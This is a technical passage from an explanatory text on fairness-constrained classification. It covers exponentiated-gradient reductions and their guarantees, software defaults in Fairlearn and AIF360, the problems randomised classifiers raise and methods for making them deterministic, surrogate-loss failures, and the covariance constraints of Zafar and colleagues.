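The argument goes back to a 1996 paper by Freund and Schapire on repeated games. It depends on the λ-player's regret, which is the difference between what the best fixed multipliers would have earned over all the rounds, chosen with hindsight, and what the λ-player actually earned. With K constraints, exponentiated gradient keeps the regret after T rounds below

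B log(K + 1) / η + ηρ²BT

where log is the natural logarithm and ρ is the largest value, ignoring sign, that any classifier in the family can give to a constraint after subtracting the slack. The first term is the cost of learning slowly, so it grows as η gets smaller. The second is the cost of overreacting to each new classifier, and it grows with η. The best choice of η balances the two, and the regret then grows only with the square root of T. Lecture notes by Kakade, in *Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, give the same square-root growth for the method in general. Regret per round therefore tends to zero.

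Let r be the regret per round. The proof shows that neither player can gain more than r by deviating from the averages.

Suppose that the λ-player switches from λ̂ to some other λ. Because L is linear, L(Q̂, λ) is the average of L(hₜ, λ) over the rounds, where hₜ is the classifier trained in round t. By the definition of regret, this exceeds the average of L(hₜ, λₜ) by at most r. Each hₜ minimizes L(·, λₜ), so L(hₜ, λₜ) is at most L(Q̂, λₜ). The average of L(Q̂, λₜ) is L(Q̂, λ̂), so the λ-player gains at most r by switching.

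Suppose the Q-player switches from Q̂ to some other Q. L(Q, λ̂) is the average of L(Q, λₜ). Because each hₜ was the best response to λₜ, this is at least the average of L(hₜ, λₜ). By the definition of regret, the average of L(hₜ, λₜ) is at most r below the average of L(hₜ, λ̂), which is L(Q̂, λ̂). So the Q-player also gains at most r by switching.

Dividing the regret bound by T gives Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues, a limit on the gap after T rounds:

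gap ≤ B log(K + 1) / (ηT) + ηρ²B

With η = ν / (2ρ²B), each term is at most ν/2 once the number of rounds reaches

4ρ²B² log(K + 1) / ν²

In the example, ρ is 0.2 and K is 2. For ν = 0.01, the theorem's recommended learning rate is 0.125, which guarantees success within 1,758 rounds. The run with η = 2 succeeded in eight rounds, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

The number of groups has little effect on this bound because it appears only inside a logarithm. Under demographic parity, going from two groups to four raises the bound by about 37% but makes a grid search impractical.

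### What the guarantee is worth

A small gap is useful only if it means that the mixture is accurate and fair. Theorem 2 makes this connection. Let Q* be the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints in the whole population, not just in the training data. If the algorithm stops with a gap of at most ν, then with high probability

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + sampling error

violation of each constraint ≤ (1 + 2ν) / B + sampling error

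where the violation is the amount beyond the permitted slack.

The term (1 + 2ν) / B comes from comparing two deviations. The λ-player could put all of B on the worst violation, and would gain at most ν by doing so:

err(Q̂) + B × violation ≤ L(Q̂, λ̂) + ν

The Q-player could switch to any mixture Q that satisfies the constraints on the training data. That mixture would incur no penalty, so it would cost at most err(Q), and again the gain is at most ν:

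L(Q̂, λ̂) ≤ err(Q) + ν

Together these give

B × violation ≤ err(Q) − err(Q̂) + 2ν

Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1 + 2ν.

Taken literally, the guarantee is expensive. For demographic parity, ρ is at most 2, and two groups produce four constraints. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the limit on the number of rounds is

16 × 10² × log(5) / 0.01² ≈ 26 million

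and the permitted violation is 1.02 / 10 = 0.102. A lender could train 26 million classifiers and still have no guarantee that a group's selection rate is within ten percentage points of the overall rate, even before sampling error.

Both numbers are very pessimistic. The 1 in the formula covers the case where the fair mixture is wrong about everyone and the unfair one is never wrong. If fairness raises the error on the training data by at most 0.05, the same argument limits the violation to (0.05 + 0.02) / 10, or 0.007. The limit on rounds also has to hold for the worst possible family of classifiers.

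More rounds can't reduce sampling error. For most families of classifiers, it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For accuracy, that number is the size of the whole dataset, but for a constraint on one group it is the size of the group. One part of the bound depends only on the number of people n and on δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept:

2/√n + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

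With δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.017 for a group of 40,000 people and 0.168 for a group of 400. The full bound is larger because it adds a term for the complexity of the family. A small group's selection rate can therefore match the overall rate on the training data but differ a good deal from it in use. Equalized odds makes the problem worse because it also divides each group by true label.

Theorem 3 shows how to choose B and ν so that the optimisation errors shrink as fast as the sampling error. In the usual case, B should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, and ν should shrink at the same rate. The upper bound on the number of rounds then grows in proportion to the square of the number of examples.

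### What the software does

The two main open-source implementations, Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, stop after 50 rounds by default. Fairlearn's documentation gives this limit for version 0.12, and AIF360 builds on Fairlearn's code. The worst case above is about half a million times as many rounds.

The defaults in an early version of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* raise the theoretical limit further. The code sets B to 1/eps, and eps defaults to 0.01, so B is 100 and the limit for ν = 0.01 is about 2.6 billion rounds. The name eps can also mislead users. Since version 0.5 it has controlled only the cap on the multipliers, and users set the slack separately when they define the constraint. Raising eps therefore lowers the maximum penalty for a violation but doesn't change the slack.

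Stopping early is reasonable because the program calculates the gap in every round, and Theorem 2 applies to any pair of moves with a small gap, regardless of how the program found the pair. If the gap is 0.003 after 50 rounds, the error on the training data is within 0.006 of the best possible, regardless of the worst-case limit. Fairlearn's documentation states its guarantee in terms of this measured gap. If no round reaches the tolerance, the program returns the mixture with the smallest gap, and the user can look up its size.

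To calculate the gap, the program needs the lowest value of L that any classifier could achieve against the average multipliers, which it gets from another training run. If the training algorithm misses the best classifier in that run, the measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

An optional linear-programming step, on by default, speeds up convergence. Algorithm 1 weights every round equally, including the early ones, when the multipliers were still far from their final values. After each round, the linear-programming step calculates the best weights for all the classifiers trained so far. This problem was too large to solve for a whole family of classifiers, but it is easy for a few dozen. In the example, U and V are both available by the end of round 2, and the linear program then gives them weights of one-third and two-thirds, with λ = 0.2 and a gap of zero. The equal-weight average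 needed eight rounds to bring the gap below 0.01.

The program compares this mixture with the equal-weight average and keeps the one with the smaller gap. It still needs the exponentiated-gradient rounds, because the linear program can't find new classifiers. The linear program also tends to produce smaller mixtures, because with K constraints it always has an optimal solution that uses at most K + 1 classifiers.

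Two other settings differ from the theory. The learning rate starts at 2/B, much higher than Theorem 1 recommends, and the program lowers it when the gap stops improving. By default, the tolerance ν depends on the statistical uncertainty in the first classifier's error, so the program doesn't run more rounds for improvements too small to detect in the data.

Every round trains a new classifier, so a 50-round run takes at least 50 times as long as ordinary training. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* guide lists this training time as a limitation, along with slow convergence and sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance.

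Documentation is another weakness. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the online documentation of popular fairness tools and couldn't find a clear statement of what kinds of protected attribute the reductions in AIF360 and Fairlearn can handle. A reader could conclude that the method works only with two groups, although Agarwal and colleagues tested it with four. The two libraries also treat the protected attribute differently. AIF360 removes it from the features by default, which makes the classifier attribute-blind, while Fairlearn users decide whether to include it.

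### Different decisions for identical people

The result is a randomised classifier. For each applicant, Fairlearn adds up the weights of the classifiers in the mixture that predict approval, which gives the probability of approval, and then draws a random number to make the decision. The same applicant can therefore get different decisions on different runs. Users can fix the random seed to reproduce a batch of decisions, but two identical applicants in the batch still get separate draws.

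How many people this affects depends on how often the classifiers in the mixture disagree. In the earlier example of a lender with 1,000 applicants, one mixture used one classifier for 60% of decisions and another for 40%. The two classifiers disagree about the 120 members of group 0 with a 55% chance of repaying and the 120 members of group 1 with a 40% chance. Those in group 0 have a 60% probability of approval, and those in group 1 have a 40% probability. The draw doesn't affect the other 760 applicants, who get the same decision from both classifiers.

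The randomness is hard to defend for the 240 people it affects. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) collect the objections in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. Some practitioners reject random decisions on ethical grounds, and others find such classifiers hard to test, debug and visualise. The randomness also conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes, since even the same person may receive different ones.

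People can exploit a randomized classifier by trying again. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that has a 99% chance of catching each spam message, which a spammer can defeat by sending hundreds of copies. Similarly, a loan applicant with a 40% chance of approval who applies five times has a 92% chance of being approved at least once. Repeated attempts also undermine the fairness constraint, because selection rates then depend on who keeps applying.

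A partial defence is that people often accept lotteries. Cotter and colleagues note that participants may consider a lottery fair if they trust the mechanism, whatever their own result. This defence suits a school that must divide a fixed number of places among equally qualified applicants, each of whom enters only once. It applies less well when a program presents its decision as a judgement about the individual, as a lender's does.

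### When randomness improves accuracy

Randomness can also make fairness cheaper. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example in which it halves the cost of demographic parity. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not Alekh Agarwal of the reductions paper.) Scaled up to 800 loan applicants, their example looks like this:

| | Would repay | Would default |
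|---|---|---|
| Group 0, all with the same features | 300 | 100 |
| Group 1, with those same features | 100 | 100 |
| Group 1, with other features | 0 | 200 |

The lender may use the protected attribute but can't tell the members of any one row apart. If it ignores fairness, it makes at least 200 mistakes, an error of 25%. A deterministic classifier must approve all of group 0 or none of it, so it can reach parity only by approving all 800 applicants or refusing them all. Either way, the error is 50%. A randomised classifier can approve the 200 people in group 1 who share group 0's features, along with a random half of group 0. Both selection rates are then 50%, and the error is 37.5%.

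Agarwal and Deshpande also show that the best randomised classifier needs very little randomness. For demographic parity, it ranks the members of each group by their probability of a positive label and approves the same top share of every group. It has to randomise only if the cut-off splits a set of people with the same probability, which can happen at most once per group. Their proof also implies that one can choose the share so that at least one group needs no randomness.

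This result assumes complete knowledge of the population and covers classifiers that may use the protected attribute and draw any distinction the features allow. When hardly any two people have the same probability, the randomness affects almost nobody. The reductions approach can randomise decisions for far more people, because it mixes whole classifiers from a limited family. In the lender example, the mixture left 240 decisions to chance, but a single classifier reached parity with a slightly lower error. A user who sees a lot of randomness may therefore be able to remove some of it by choosing a richer family. There is less scope for this with an attribute-blind classifier, because it can't apply a different cut-off to each group.

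### Removing the randomness

The usual way to make a randomised classifier deterministic is thresholding, which approves everyone whose probability of approval is above 50%. This can undo the fairness constraint completely. In the lender's mixture, thresholding approves the people whose probability is 60%, all of whom are in group 0, and refuses those whose probability is 40%, all of whom are in group 1. The result is the original unconstrained classifier, with selection rates of 60% and 40%.

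Cotter and colleagues analyse an alternative based on a hash function, which turns an applicant's features into a random-looking number between 0 and 1 that is always the same for the same features. The program approves the applicant if their probability of approval is above this number. Identical applicants therefore get identical decisions, and reapplying with the same features does not change the decision. Across many people, the numbers are spread like random draws, so the selection rates stay close to those of the mixture. If all applicants in the lender example have slightly different features, the disparity after hashing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points around zero.

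Hashing fails when many people have exactly the same features, which is also when randomness helps accuracy most. Cotter and colleagues prove that if a share s of a group has identical features and the randomised classifier approves them with probability q, then replacing it with any deterministic classifier changes some measure of performance on that group by at least s × min(q, 1 − q). In the example from Agarwal and Deshpande, everyone in group 0 has the same features and a 50% probability of approval, which makes the bound 0.5. A deterministic classifier must approve all of them or none, so the selection rate moves from 50% to 100% or 0%.

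The other problem with hashing is that a tiny change in the features produces a completely different number. A spammer could add a space to the message and try again, and a loan applicant could report an income one dollar higher. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that hashing can treat almost identical people almost as differently as possible. In their construction, everyone has a probability of approval close to 50%, and any two people receive different decisions about half the time. The randomised classifier would also give them different decisions about half the time if it drew separately for each person, but it counts as fair under their definition because the two people's probabilities of approval are nearly equal.

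Wu and colleagues examine a simpler method that avoids the problem by drawing one random threshold for everybody. People with similar probabilities then usually get the same decision, and selection rates are correct on average over all possible thresholds, but the lender draws only once. In the example, a threshold below 0.4 has a 40% chance and approves both disputed sets, which leaves a disparity of 10 points in favour of group 1. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 has a 20% chance and leaves a disparity of 20 points in favour of group 0. Only a threshold above 0.6, which has the remaining 40% chance, gives exact parity.

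Their proposed compromise uses a locality-sensitive hash, which usually puts similar people in the same bucket, and assigns a random-looking threshold to each bucket. If the approval probabilities of two people at distance d differ by at most αd, the chance that they receive different decisions is at most (α + 1/2)d, plus a small term that shrinks as the number of possible thresholds grows. Selection rates become less accurate if many people end up in the same bucket. Someone also has to decide what makes two applicants similar, which may be as contentious as the choice of fairness constraint.

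Cotter and colleagues propose variable binning for mixtures of a few classifiers, such as those the reductions approach produces. The method arranges people along a line according to their features and divides the line into clusters. It then splits each cluster into one segment per classifier, sized in proportion to that classifier's weight. Each classifier makes all the decisions in its segments, so most people get the same classifier as their nearest neighbours.

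They compared these methods on six datasets, using mixtures of three to five linear classifiers. The true positive rate in a protected group had to match the rate in the whole population at four different false positive rates. Thresholding did badly on three datasets. On data about law students and the bar exam, it shifted the fairness measure by 0.11 on new examples, compared with 0.03 for hashing and 0.02 for variable binning. Variable binning was less dependable in a second experiment, where the distribution of predicted numbers had to match. On comments from Wikipedia, it shifted the fairness measure by 0.18, while hashing shifted it by 0.01.

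## The convex loss inside the learning step

The guarantees of the reductions approach assume that each training run returns the classifier in the family with the lowest weighted error. Practical training algorithms instead minimise a convex surrogate, such as logistic loss, and may return a different classifier. This is the only place the reductions approach uses a convex surrogate. It weakens the guarantee on accuracy, but the program still measures disparity by counting actual decisions.

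### Why nobody uses an exact learner

Agarwal and colleagues note that cost-sensitive algorithms are readily available for several common kinds of classifier. In their experiments they use weighted logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees to form a score. Both come from the software library scikit-learn. Neither minimises the weighted error directly.

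An exact search is easy with one feature, because 1,000 people allow only 2,000 linear rules and a program can try them all. With ten features, a linear rule can divide the same people in about 5 × 10²³ ways. Mixed-integer programming searches such possibilities systematically and can sometimes find the exact optimum. But *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as computationally intensive and poorly suited to large datasets.

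A much faster exact method probably doesn't exist. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point to results showing that finding the best linear classifier is computationally hard in the worst case when no linear classifier fits the data perfectly. The same holds for conjunctions, which approve anyone who meets every condition on a list. Using a convex loss for accuracy while keeping the fairness constraint exact doesn't help either. They cite a 2017 proof by Woodworth and colleagues that approximately minimising a linear classifier's hinge loss is still hard if false positive rates must match across groups. (The false positive rate is the share of people with negative labels who get a yes.)

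The reductions approach avoids that combination by moving the constraint into the weights. If the score is linear, each training run is then an ordinary convex problem, but its solution may not be the best response.

### A case where logistic regression fails

Suppose 300 loan applicants have a single feature x, the number of earlier loans they have repaid. Each group has 150 members.

| x | Group 0: repayers, defaulters | Group 1: repayers, defaulters |
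|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 25 | 25, 50 |
| 1 | 35, 40 | 10, 15 |
| 2 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |

Of the two linear rules that matter here, the strict one approves only people with x = 2. It refuses 70 repayers and approves no defaulters, so its error is 23.3%, and it approves exactly a third of each group. The lenient rule also approves people with x = 1. Its error is 26.7%, and its selection rates are 83.3% for group 0 and 50% for group 1. The strict rule has both a lower error and a smaller gap in selection rates, so an exact learner would return it in the first round and the algorithm would stop there.

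Weighted logistic regression never finds the strict rule. With multipliers of +0.1 for group 0 and −0.1 for group 1, for example, repayers have a weight of 0.8 in group 0 and 1.2 in group 1, and defaulters have the reverse. Repayers make up 30% of the weight at x = 0, 40% at x = 1 and 100% at x = 2, so the strict rule is still the best response. But logistic regression fits probabilities of 20%, 60% and 90%, and therefore approves people with x = 1. The objective, including the fairness penalty, is 0.300 for the lenient rule and only 0.233 for the strict rule.

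The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A linear score makes the fitted odds change by the same factor at each step in x. Here the factor is six, and the odds are 0.25, 1.5 and 9. To get close to 100% at x = 2, the curve has to rise so steeply that it passes 50% before x = 1.

Changing the multipliers doesn't solve the problem. Logistic regression makes the average fitted probability equal to the share of weight on positive labels, which here is above half for any multipliers. Each value of x also carries the same total weight, and x = 1 is the middle value, so its fitted probability must be above half too. The classifier therefore always approves people with x = 1.

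Now run Algorithm 1 with zero slack and a cap of B = 1. Every round produces the lenient rule, and the λ-player gradually puts almost the whole cap on the violated constraints. Each group's selection rate is 16.7 percentage points from the overall rate, so the cost approaches

0.267 + 1 × 0.167 = 0.433

The λ-player now has almost nothing left to gain. To check whether the Q-player can improve, the program trains once more against the average multipliers, but it gets the lenient rule again. The measured gap shrinks towards zero, so the program stops. The true gap is about 0.20, because switching to the strict rule would have reduced the cost to 0.233.

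A lender who trusted the measured gap would wrongly conclude that parity requires giving up about 17 percentage points of accuracy, because if the true gap were zero, any classifier that satisfied parity would have an error of at least 43.3%. In fact, it is possible to achieve parity and reduce the error by 3 points. Raising the cap to 3 makes the problem worse, because the weights eventually become so extreme that logistic regression approves everyone. This achieves parity with an error of exactly 43.3%, which seems to confirm the lender's conclusion.

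### What remains of the guarantee

Let εₜ be the amount by which the classifier trained in round t costs more than the true best response. The convergence proof used the fact that each classifier was a best response once for each player. If the classifiers are only approximate best responses, each use adds the average of the εₜ, written ε̄. The bound on the true gap becomes

gap ≤ r + ε̄

where r is the λ-player's regret per round. More rounds reduce r, but they don't reduce ε̄.

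Recent papers prove versions of this result in other settings. Zhang and colleagues bound the gap in their multi-class method by the learner's average error per round plus a term that shrinks as the square root of the number of rounds grows. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* restates its convergence guarantee for a learner that comes within a fixed tolerance of the best response. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) includes the same extra term for programs that learn a sequence of actions by trial and error. These bounds are reassuring if the learner's error is known to be small, but measuring that error would require the exact minimiser, which the user lacks.

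The stopping test has a related problem. If the learner misses the best response to the average multipliers by an amount ε, the calculated minimum cost is too high by ε, and the measured gap can be too small by as much. Writing ν̂ for the measured gap, the combined guarantee on the training data is

err(Q̂) + B × violation ≤ err(Q) + 2ν̂ + ε

for every mixture Q that satisfies the constraints. The program reports ν̂ but can't report ε. A user can make the test stricter by trying other learning algorithms against the same multipliers and keeping the lowest cost any of them achieves. In the loan example, a decision tree with a single split could find the strict rule and reveal the missing 0.20. If none of the alternatives does better, though, that doesn't prove the original classifier is optimal.

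The logistic loss doesn't affect how disparity is measured, because the program calculates selection rates from yes-or-no decisions. The λ-player's best response is also exact, because with a few groups it only has to pick the largest violation from a short list. In the loan example, anyone who counts the approvals will find selection rates of 83.3% and 50%, however small the reported gap. An inexact learner can leave a violation in place, or make it look as if removing it would add too much error, but the violation will still show up when measured on the training data.

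### When the surrogate does no harm

The failure in the example comes from combining logistic loss with a linear score. A model with a separate score for each value of x would fit a probability of 40% at x = 1 and reject those applicants, as the best response does.

Song and colleagues state the general condition, which Scott proved in 2012. Suppose the cheapest decision is a yes whenever the probability of a positive label is above α. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the surrogate losses for positive and negative labels, both convex functions of the score with a well-defined slope at zero. Minimising the surrogate then gives the cheapest decisions, for any distribution of the data, exactly when

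ℓ₁′(0) < 0, ℓ₀′(0) > 0 and αℓ₁′(0) + (1 − α)ℓ₀′(0) = 0

Weighted logistic loss meets this condition. With weights of 0.8 on positive labels and 1.2 on negative ones, the slopes at zero are −0.4 and +0.6, which balance at α = 0.6, the 60% threshold that the reduction requires for a group with an adjustment of +0.2. Weighted hinge loss has slopes of −0.8 and +1.2 and gives the same threshold. A second result, known as calibration, covers learners that don't quite reach the minimum. If the surrogate loss is close to its lowest possible value, the weighted error of the decisions is also close to its lowest value.

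Both results assume that the score can be any function of the features. They still apply to a linear model if the best unrestricted score happens to be linear, but fairness weights can make that score nonlinear. Suppose the log-odds of repaying are linear in the features. If the protected attribute is one of the features, the weights only shift each group's log-odds by a constant, which the coefficient on that attribute can absorb. An attribute-blind model has no such coefficient, and the shift it needs depends on how likely people with given features are to belong to each group, so it needn't be linear in the features. A logistic model that was correct before the reduction can therefore become misspecified as soon as the multipliers move away from zero.

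*FedFACT* (2025) applies a similar game to federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their data. It gives each example a cost-sensitive loss, calibrated so that minimising it also solves the learner's side of the game. The paper proves that the algorithm reaches an approximate saddle point.

### Heuristic learners on both sides

The most detailed evidence on inexact learners comes from Kearns and colleagues, who extended the game to a very large number of groups. They were concerned about classifiers that look fair for each protected attribute separately but not for combinations of them. In their example, a classifier approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, yet no black woman is approved.

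Kearns and colleagues require similar false positive rates across every subgroup that a linear rule on the protected attributes can define. There are too many subgroups to check one by one, so finding the most violated constraint becomes a learning problem. They prove that this problem is as hard in the worst case as finding the best classifier. Their guarantees assume exact solvers for both players, which they acknowledge "do not exist in practice".

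In their experiments, both players use linear regression. The learner fits one regression to the cost of a no and another to the cost of a yes, then picks the decision with the lower predicted cost. This replaces weighted error with squared error, and it fails in the same way as logistic regression in the loan example. With multipliers of ±0.1, the average cost of a no for people with x = 1 is 0.20 lower than that of a yes, but the regressions predict that it is 0.13 higher.

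The first test used records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes, to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Most runs had roughly settled by 8,000 rounds, though a few had not. The resulting classifiers ranged from about 12% error with the most unfairness to 21% error with none detected.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) then tested the algorithm on four datasets, with mixed results. On data about law students, it converged within thousands of rounds, and looser fairness limits generally gave lower error, as the theory predicts. On a balanced sample of 2,021 people from the Adult data, it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, with no clear relationship between the fairness limit and the error. The researchers suspect that the heuristic learners caused this. Another possible cause is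 fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves, because it has no proven limit on the number of rounds.

Another result points more directly to the learners. The researchers also ran their own version of the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, which constrained each protected attribute only separately. In a few cases, its classifiers were slightly better in both error and subgroup fairness than any from the algorithm designed for subgroups. This would be impossible with exact learners, because the subgroup algorithm would already have found the best available trade-off. The oscillating runs still produced many classifiers with different balances of error and fairness, from which a user could choose.

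When the λ-player uses a heuristic, the measured disparity is no longer reliable either, because the regression may miss the worst-treated subgroup and so gives only a lower bound on unfairness. Kearns and colleagues checked for this on the crime data by using only two protected attributes and testing 400 subgroups directly. They scored each subgroup by the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, scaled down for small subgroups. The worst score fell from 0.028 in the first round to below 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds, so the heuristic had not missed anything large. Such a direct check isn't practical with all 18 attributes.

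### Neural networks and repeated training

A neural network can represent far more complicated scores than a linear model, which reduces the problem in the loan example. However, logistic loss is convex in the score but not in the network's parameters, so training may not minimise the surrogate. Repeated training also takes a lot of computation, since 50 rounds can require 100 training runs when those for calculating the gap are included.

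Retraining a classifier at every iteration is practical for small models on tabular data. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients taking medication for opioid use disorder, does this with reweighted data. Larger networks add a storage problem, because the final mixture needs a copy of every classifier with positive weight. For this reason, *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used grid search instead of exponentiated gradient for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters.

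A very flexible model, such as a neural network, can classify every training example correctly. It then satisfies equalized odds on the training data, so the multipliers have nothing to correct, even if the model makes many more mistakes about one group in new data. Deng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute. With ordinary training and a fairness tolerance of 0.01, the violation of equalized odds was 6.7% on the training images and 20.3% on the test images. Logistic regression trained on the Adult data with exponentiated gradient and the same tolerance had a violation of about 6.8% on both the training and test data.

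Their remedy changes the loss inside the learning step so that examples from small subgroups must be further from the decision boundary. This reduced the test violation on the photographs to 2.8%. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each method's settings based on its performance on the test images.

Another option is to train only once. With unrestricted scores, changing the multipliers changes only the threshold that each person's probability has to pass, so the model doesn't need retraining each time. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method does this by estimating the probabilities of each label and group from the features, then solving a convex problem to find the multipliers. They make that problem smooth by adding a small reward for randomness to the objective, which turns sharp thresholds into gradually changing probabilities of each decision.

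In the loan example, adjusting thresholds this way finds the strict rule even from a flawed logistic model. Without fairness weights, logistic regression estimates a 61% chance of repayment at x = 1, but the true figure is 45%. Three-quarters of applicants with x = 1 belong to group 0, so adjustments of +0.5 for group 0 and −0.5 for group 1 raise the threshold at x = 1 to 62.5%, and the classifier refuses these applicants. Applicants with x = 2 are evenly split between the groups, so their threshold stays at 50% and they are approved. A larger error in the estimated probabilities would require a larger adjustment, and a large enough adjustment would approve applicants with x = 0.

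## Covariance constraints: the convex relaxation of Zafar and colleagues

The reductions approach trains many classifiers and mixes them, while Zafar and colleagues solve a single convex problem and get a single deterministic classifier. They can do this because they use a convex proxy in the fairness constraint.

### From counting decisions to averaging scores

Suppose there are two groups, coded A = 0 and A = 1, which make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the n people in the training data. Let Ā be the average of A, which equals p₁. The number Aᵢ − Ā is then positive for everyone in group 1 and negative for everyone in group 0. This makes it possible to write the difference between the two selection rates as one weighted sum of indicators:

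disparity = 1/(p₀p₁) × (1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) × 1{f(Xᵢ) > 0}

Apart from the constant in front, this is the covariance between the protected attribute and the decision. The relaxation replaces the indicator with the score, as Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, describe it. Without the constant, the result is the decision boundary covariance:

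(1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) × f(Xᵢ)

The covariance equals p₀p₁ times the difference between the two groups' average scores. A covariance of zero therefore means that the groups have the same average score, though their selection rates may still differ.

In the earlier example with four people, group 0 has x = 6 and x = 7, group 1 has x = 2 and x = 3, and the score is x − t. With t = 5, the scores are 1 and 2 in group 0 and −3 and −2 in group 1. The averages are 1.5 and −2.5, so the covariance is 0.25 × (−4) = −1. Changing t shifts every score by the same amount, so the covariance stays at −1 while the disparity ranges from 0 to 100 percentage points. Training can change the covariance only by changing how the score depends on the features.

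### Why the training problem stays convex

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of coefficients, one for each feature, and one extra feature always equals 1 to allow for a constant. The covariance is then

w·u, where u = (1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) Xᵢ

The vector u holds the covariance between the protected attribute and each feature. It doesn't depend on w, so a program can calculate it once before training. Requiring w·u to lie between −c and c restricts the coefficients to the region between two parallel planes, which is convex.

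Zafar and colleagues justify this step by saying that the score is convex in the coefficients. The argument works because the score is linear. Convexity alone wouldn't be enough, because Aᵢ − Ā is negative for one group.

For example, suppose a lender uses income and payment history, and their covariances with the protected attribute are −0.30 and 0.10. With c = 0, the coefficients must satisfy

−0.30 × w₁ + 0.10 × w₂ = 0

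so payment history must have three times the coefficient of income. Training still chooses the overall size of the coefficients and the constant.

The full problem for logistic regression is

minimise Σ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) subject to −c ≤ w·u ≤ c

where m is again the score with its sign arranged so that positive means correct. A linear support vector machine replaces the logistic loss with hinge loss and adds a penalty on large coefficients, but the constraint is the same. Nonlinear support vector machines calculate the score as a weighted sum of a person's similarities to the training examples. That score is linear in the weights, so the constraint is linear in them too.

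The classifier is attribute-blind if A is not among the features, because u is used only in training. Each protected attribute gets its own constraint, and an attribute with more than two values, such as race, needs one for each value. In a 2019 journal version, Zafar and colleagues suggest adding a constraint for every combination of attributes to protect groups such as black women.

Because the problem is convex, no other classifier in the family can have both a lower training loss and a smaller covariance than the solution. But these are proxies for the error rate and the disparity, both of which might still be lower for another classifier.

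As in the reductions approach, a multiplier λ can replace the constraint, so that the objective becomes the training loss plus λ times the covariance. In a population with 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, Aᵢ − Ā is −0.4 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1. The reduction's cost adjustments for the same population, 0.2 and −0.3, had the same proportions. But the reduction applies its adjustment once for each approval, whereas an applicant's contribution to the covariance is proportional to their score. An applicant with a score of 4 counts four times as much as one with a score of 1, although both are approved.

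### Capping the loss instead

A strict fairness constraint may cost an employer more accuracy than it can accept. Under the "business necessity" clause of US disparate-impact law, as Zafar and colleagues describe it, an employer can justify some disparate impact if it needs it to meet performance goals, but must keep that impact as small as possible. They therefore also offer the reverse problem:

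minimise |w·u| subject to L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(w*)

Here L is the training loss, w* is the solution without any fairness constraint, and γ is the extra loss that the employer will tolerate, as a fraction of the loss at w*. With γ = 0.05, the loss can rise by up to 5%, but the number of mistakes can rise by more than that, since L is only a surrogate for it. Logistic regression normally has only one best solution, so γ = 0 would return the original classifier, although the paper presents this setting as a way to get maximum fairness without losing accuracy.

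The cap can also apply to individuals, with a separate limit γᵢ on how much each person i's loss can rise. If someone has a positive label and γᵢ = 0, their estimated probability of a positive label can't fall below what it was without the fairness constraint. A bank could use this to avoid turning away customers whom its original classifier would have approved. These limits are stricter than one cap on the total, so they can reduce accuracy more for the same level of fairness.

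### The same constraint from bounds on the indicator

Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, reach the same constraint without mentioning covariance. They assume that every score lies between −R and R for some number R, and enclose the indicator between two straight lines:

f/R ≤ 1{f > 0} ≤ 1 + f/R

Both inequalities hold whether or not f is positive. When f is positive, the indicator is 1, f/R is at most 1, and 1 + f/R is more than 1. When f is zero or negative, the indicator is 0, f/R is at most 0, and 1 + f/R is at least 0.

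To bound the disparity from above, one uses the upper line for group 1 and the lower line for group 0, which enters with a minus sign:

disparity ≤ 1 + (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0) / R

The right-hand side depends only on the difference in average scores, so limiting the disparity this way constrains that difference. Olfat and Aswani point out that this constraint is equivalent to the one used by Zafar and colleagues, and that it does not depend on the classifier's threshold.

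However, the derivation doesn't supply a usable limit. If the largest acceptable disparity is d, the formula in the paper limits the difference in average scores to R(d − 1) in either direction. This limit is negative whenever d is below 1, so no classifier can meet it. Swapping the two lines gives a lower bound on the disparity and a limit of R(1 + d). Every classifier that meets the real constraint also meets this one, but so do many others. With R = 5 and d = 0.1, the average scores could differ by 5.5 out of a possible 10. Olfat and Aswani call the relaxation "fairly weak". In practice they absorb R into the limit and tune it, so the bounds no longer guarantee anything about the disparity.

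### Equality of opportunity

For equality of opportunity, one can calculate the same average scores using only people whose true label is positive. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, do this. Let v₀ and v₁ be the average feature vectors of the people with positive labels in each group. Their constraint is

|w·(v₁ − v₀)| ≤ c

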